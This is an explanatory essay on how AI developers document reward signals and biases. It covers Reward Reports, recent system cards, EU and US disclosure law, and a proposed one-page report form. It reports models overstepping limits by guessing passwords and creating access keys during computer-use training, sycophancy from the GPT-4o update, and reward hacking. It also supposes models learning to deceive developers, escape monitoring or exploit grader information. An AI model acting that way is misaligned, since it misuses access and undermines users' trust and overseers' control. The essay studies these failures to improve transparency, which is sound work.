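A product can make an inherited bias worse. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, giving the model a profile of the user made inappropriate agreement more common, and a tutor that remembers each pupil gives the model such a profile. If the tutor's developers knew that the underlying model already agreed too readily, they could compare the tutor's answers with memory on and off before launch.

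When a developer fine-tunes a model that another developer has already tuned, a KL penalty keeps the new model close to the old one's biases. The second developer can't tell which of its model's behaviours came from its own reward unless it knows what the first reward reinforced.

A developer who downloads an open reward model needs to know which language model it started from and where its training prompts came from, because Malik and colleagues found that results dropped sharply when either differed from the developer's own model or prompts. The developer also needs to know which corrections the maker has already applied. Otherwise, a developer who assumes that reward models favour long answers might add a length penalty to one that already penalises padding in maths solutions.

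### Proposals for documenting rewards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that describes a trained model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) argues that a card for each version is not enough when a system learns from feedback. Successive updates can undo earlier efforts to manage harm, and a card doesn't record why the designers chose an objective or what evidence would make them reconsider it.

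Their alternative, the Reward Report, is a document that the developer keeps updating after release. It has six sections: basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance. The developer lists every measure included in the reward and, separately, those it monitors but has left out, with the reasons. It also explains how it combined several terms into one score, what biases could enter when it measures them, and any reward hacking it knows about. A changelog records each update and what prompted it.

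With the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI began training on the same user clicks that it used to judge updates. In a Reward Report, the clicks would have moved from the list of measures used for evaluation to the list used for training, and readers could have asked what independent check remained.

Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback, to write an example Reward Report. Writing it raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make Meta take it offline, and who could veto its public operation. The Reward Report form also has to suit traffic control and film recommendations, so it has no specific field for agreement among raters or disagreement between reward models. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues,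 2022) presented an earlier version of the idea to policymakers.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues for opening up the reward model itself. Outsiders can attack a chat model by typing prompts into it, even if its developer discloses nothing about it, but they can't do the same with a private reward model. The developer may reuse that reward model to train the next chat model, so a hidden fault can carry over from one product to the next.

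They want developers to answer questions about three parts of the process. The first is the language model underneath the reward model. There is now evidence to support asking about it, as Christian and colleagues report that the starting model explained over a quarter of the variation in how ten leading reward models ranked words. The second is the raters, including who they are, how their workplace affects their choices, and whether the developer treats their disagreement as noise or as information. The third is optimisation, including whether training should give a comparison about healthcare the same weight as one about food.

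Lambert and colleagues also propose testing reward models the way developers test chat models. A tester would compare scores for harmful and neutral texts and search for strings that score unexpectedly high or low. The researchers put agreement between reward models and people at roughly 60% to 75% in published work, and warn that a single average can hide the views of underrepresented groups.

### What developers publish

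Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. Its passages on training describe the aim, an assistant that behaves in line with the values in Anthropic's published constitution, but don't list any reward signals or weights. Workers from outside platforms selected preferred answers and tested the model's safety, but these passages don't include how many workers there were or how often they agreed.

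The card is far more specific about faults in one group of automatic rewards. During reinforcement learning, the model practised operating a computer through its screen. Some tasks began with a login page but supplied no password, so training rewarded the model for guessing common passwords or even creating new access keys. Anthropic then built a test from tasks without this fault. Every production Claude model in the test tried to guess credentials in 100% of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious ways around the restrictions in about 20%. Earlier models behaved the same way, so the faulty tasks in this training run can't be the whole explanation.

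Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks and found that about half rewarded such behaviour or left openings for it. It removed those tasks from future training runs until it could improve them. Its earlier checks had missed the faults because they used weaker models that couldn't find the loopholes, and because nobody had rechecked old tasks after the checks improved. A company that builds a browsing agent on Fable 5.1 can use this information, for example by stopping the agent whenever it reaches a login page.

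There is no comparable account of learned preferences. Anthropic's review of its training data covers cheating, lying about completed work, misuse of credentials, and awareness of graders. It doesn't report how much agreement, length or hedging changes the reward, which matters more to the developer of a homework tutor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. Its section on data and training doesn't describe that grading or name any reward signals, weights or raters. Yet in its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI wrote that the set of reward signals and their relative weights shape a model's final behaviour.

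Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) refers readers to the previous model's card for details of training data. That card, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), mentions human-preference data and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" but doesn't explain who the humans or critics are. The known limitations are general, such as hallucinations and occasional slowness. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a university index of how much AI developers disclose, marks Google's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed". Google had introduced its list of methods with "for example", so readers couldn't tell whether it was complete.

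Documentation for open reward models has different gaps. In 2025, the Chinese company Skywork published a model card for its second generation of reward models. The card names the language model each was built on, gives the size of the training set (26 million comparisons) and lists scores on seven benchmarks. A developer can therefore check whether the underlying language model matches its own. The card includes no measurements of the length, order or hedging biases that Fein and colleagues later found.

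Companies used to publish more. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT describes the raters, reports how often they agreed with each other, and gives the size of the reward model and the KL weight (β = 0.02).

### OpenAI's promise about release notes

OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 ChatGPT update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI later called this an error and admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce future updates, subtle or not, and to explain the known limitations of incremental ones.

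OpenAI has kept at least part of that promise. In August 2025 it announced a subtle change that made GPT-5 warmer, and said its internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. In 2026 it identified the reward responsible for the goblin habit and described its attempted repairs, but only after several models had shown the habit. The GPT-6 Astra card has a dated change log with six entries from its first month. In one, OpenAI corrects health benchmark results after finding a mistake in the test settings. The entries concern evaluations and related products, and none describes a change to a reward.

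Outsiders can't fully check OpenAI's promise, because they don't have a list of its unannounced updates. They could run the same prompts every week and look for sudden changes, but random variation and changes to the system prompt would make small updates hard to identify. The promise also covers limitations but not their causes, so OpenAI could warn in a release note that a model flatters users without mentioning that the company had started to train on their clicks.

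### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. (Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027.) Providers must prepare one set of documents for regulators, under Annex XI, and another for developers who build the model into their own systems, under Annex XII. These are the minimum contents that bear on rewards:

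| Information | Regulators (Annex XI) | Downstream developers (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model is designed to optimise for | Yes | No |
| Key design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | No |
| Type, origin and curation of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Methods for detecting biases in the data | Yes | No |
| Alignment and fine-tuning measures | Only for models with systemic risk | No |

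Developers who could adapt their products to a reward bias have no explicit right to learn what the reward was. Regulators do, because the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the Annex XI documents up to date and give them, on request, to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory body) or national authorities.

Developers may be helped by a broader duty, which requires that the documents they receive also give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A measured tendency to agree with mistaken users is arguably a limitation, whatever caused it. A provider that knew of a large bias and left it out would be taking a legal risk, though under the current wording, how much detail is enough is very open to dispute.

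The Commission's voluntary code of practice includes a form for these documents, and boxes on the form show who receives each item. Regulators, but not downstream developers, receive the description of the training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for. The form's sample answer describes post-training on human preferences to align the model with human values and make it more useful. A provider could give an equally general answer without disclosing anything about raters, weights or known biases.

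Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary covers data, so developers and regulators can learn little from it about the reward model's errors. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes kinds of public datasets and how OpenAI filtered them.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. An open reward model probably falls outside the rules entirely, because the Commission's guidelines apply the rules to models that can generate text, speech, images or video, and a reward model produces a score.

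California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, address catastrophic risk and do not require developers to describe reward signals, raters or reward biases. California requires developers of frontier models to publish basic facts about a model at release, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers there must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York will require large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

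These laws cover a reward fault only through its consequences. If faulty training taught a model to deceive its developer and escape monitoring, and this materially increased catastrophic risk, California's duty to report incidents would apply. The flattering GPT-4o update would almost certainly not qualify, because the state's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a few listed kinds. In the EU, the new thumbs signal would belong in the documents for regulators, but developers whose products ran on the model would have no explicit right to be told about it.

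### A one-page report

A short standard form could give downstream developers most of what they lack. Outsiders have already measured enough to fill in much of one for Skywork-Llama-8B, an open reward model that other developers can download:

| Field | Published information |
|---|---|
| Signals and weights | One learned score; the developer who reuses it sets the weight |
| Raters and agreement | 26 million comparisons, curated by people and language models; no agreement rate |
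| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Measured biases | Padding a correct maths solution cuts how often it wins from 75.2% to 67.7%. Moving the correct option in a list changes accuracy by 24 points on maths and about 2 on general knowledge. Direct wrong answers tend to beat hedged wrong ones. |
| Ensemble disagreement by subject | No figures |
| Predicted change in behaviour | No figures |
| Observed change in behaviour | With an added length penalty, a small Llama model became more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, neither changed. |
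| Repairs | Removing the length direction raises the padded result to 69.8%. A similar repair cuts the order gap on maths from 24 points to 19. |
| Untested areas | The measurements above say little about long conversations or personal advice |

The measured biases and repairs come from Fein and colleagues, and the observed change comes from Lamparth and colleagues. Even with gaps, the page would help a developer more than a leaderboard position, because it shows that an extra length penalty is risky and that the order of options needs testing, especially on maths.

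Other projects show that developers can fill in the empty fields. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues measured how much the reward models in an ensemble disagreed on each subject, and found a disagreement of about 1.2 points for chat and 0.1 for reasoning on a 20-point scale. A report should describe such ensemble figures as lower limits on the uncertainty.

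Predictions are the weakest field. Shapira and colleagues tested only the direction of a change. A developer could publish a predicted range before training, such as the 15% to 78% in the earlier example, and add the observed rate afterward. If that rate fell far outside the range, others would have reason not to rely on the developer's forecasts.

A company reporting on a tuned model would have to list several signals, and their weights alone can mislead readers about how much influence each one has. Suppose a helpfulness score has a weight of 1 and typically varies by 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, while a personality score has a weight of 0.3 and varies by 3. Multiplying weight by variation gives 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for personality, so the personality score has nearly twice the influence despite its smaller weight. The report should therefore give this product as well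 as the weight for each signal.

The form needs to list the KL weight, β, beside each reward gap because the same gap can have very different effects at different weights. For a trait with a gap of 0.4, the exponential formula multiplies the odds by about 1.5 at β = 1, but by nearly 500 million at InstructGPT's β of 0.02. Real training changes the odds far less than that, so the form needs the observed change too.

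Developers could disclose untested areas as Anthropic does in its card, which lists possible blind spots in its automated behaviour tests, including very long tasks, groups of models working together, and languages other than English. A company that plans to sell a tutor in Portuguese learns from that list that it has to run its own tests.

### Objections to publishing it

While preparing its card, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. The instructions favoured openness but made exceptions for competitively sensitive information, details that could help people misuse the model, and claims Anthropic couldn't substantiate. The same three concerns would be the main objections to a reward report.

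Protecting trade secrets is a serious reason to withhold exact weights, scoring instructions and preference data, which take money and skill to develop and which a competitor could copy. It is a much weaker reason to withhold measured biases in behaviour, because a competitor with access to the model can measure, for example, how often it agrees with mistaken users. A company could give regulators the weights, give downstream developers the reward gaps and test results, and publish a shorter version for everyone else. SB 53 already has a workable rule for its own documents, which lets developers remove trade secrets but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

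A fixed form also makes omissions easier to see, because a named field marked "withheld" shows readers what to ask about. In a long narrative, they may not notice that anything is missing. Anthropic published Mythos 5's review of the draft card, which found the draft accurate but questioned what Anthropic had left out, including two observations similar to an incident that the card describes. Anthropic replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe them. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own model, so its review is weak evidence of the card's overall quality.

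Publishing a bias can help people exploit it. If a shopping assistant favours the first product in a list, a seller who knows this will try to appear first. But sellers can discover the bias by experiment, and the assistant's developer can remove most of the advantage by shuffling the list, so publishing it seems to help the developer more. Publishing an exact string of text that earns an absurdly high score is riskier, particularly if a company runs the reward model live to choose between answers. Whoever finds such strings can report publicly that they exist and share the examples privately.

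Later models might also learn from public reward reports that enter their training data. A reward-seeking model could use the reports as o3 used the invented documents about graders. Nobody has tested whether a few real reports among trillions of words would have any effect. Developers can reduce the risk with little effort by filtering the reports out of their training data, which is easier if every report contains the same unusual marker.

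The third concern, false precision, is a good reason for developers to change how they report the numbers, but not to omit them. The size of a bias depends on the prompts, so averaging Skywork-Llama-8B's order gaps on maths and general knowledge would mislead developers in both fields. Each figure should come with the prompts used to measure it, the number of answers and the range of uncertainty. It should also include the date and model version, because an update to any one signal can change the effect of all the others.
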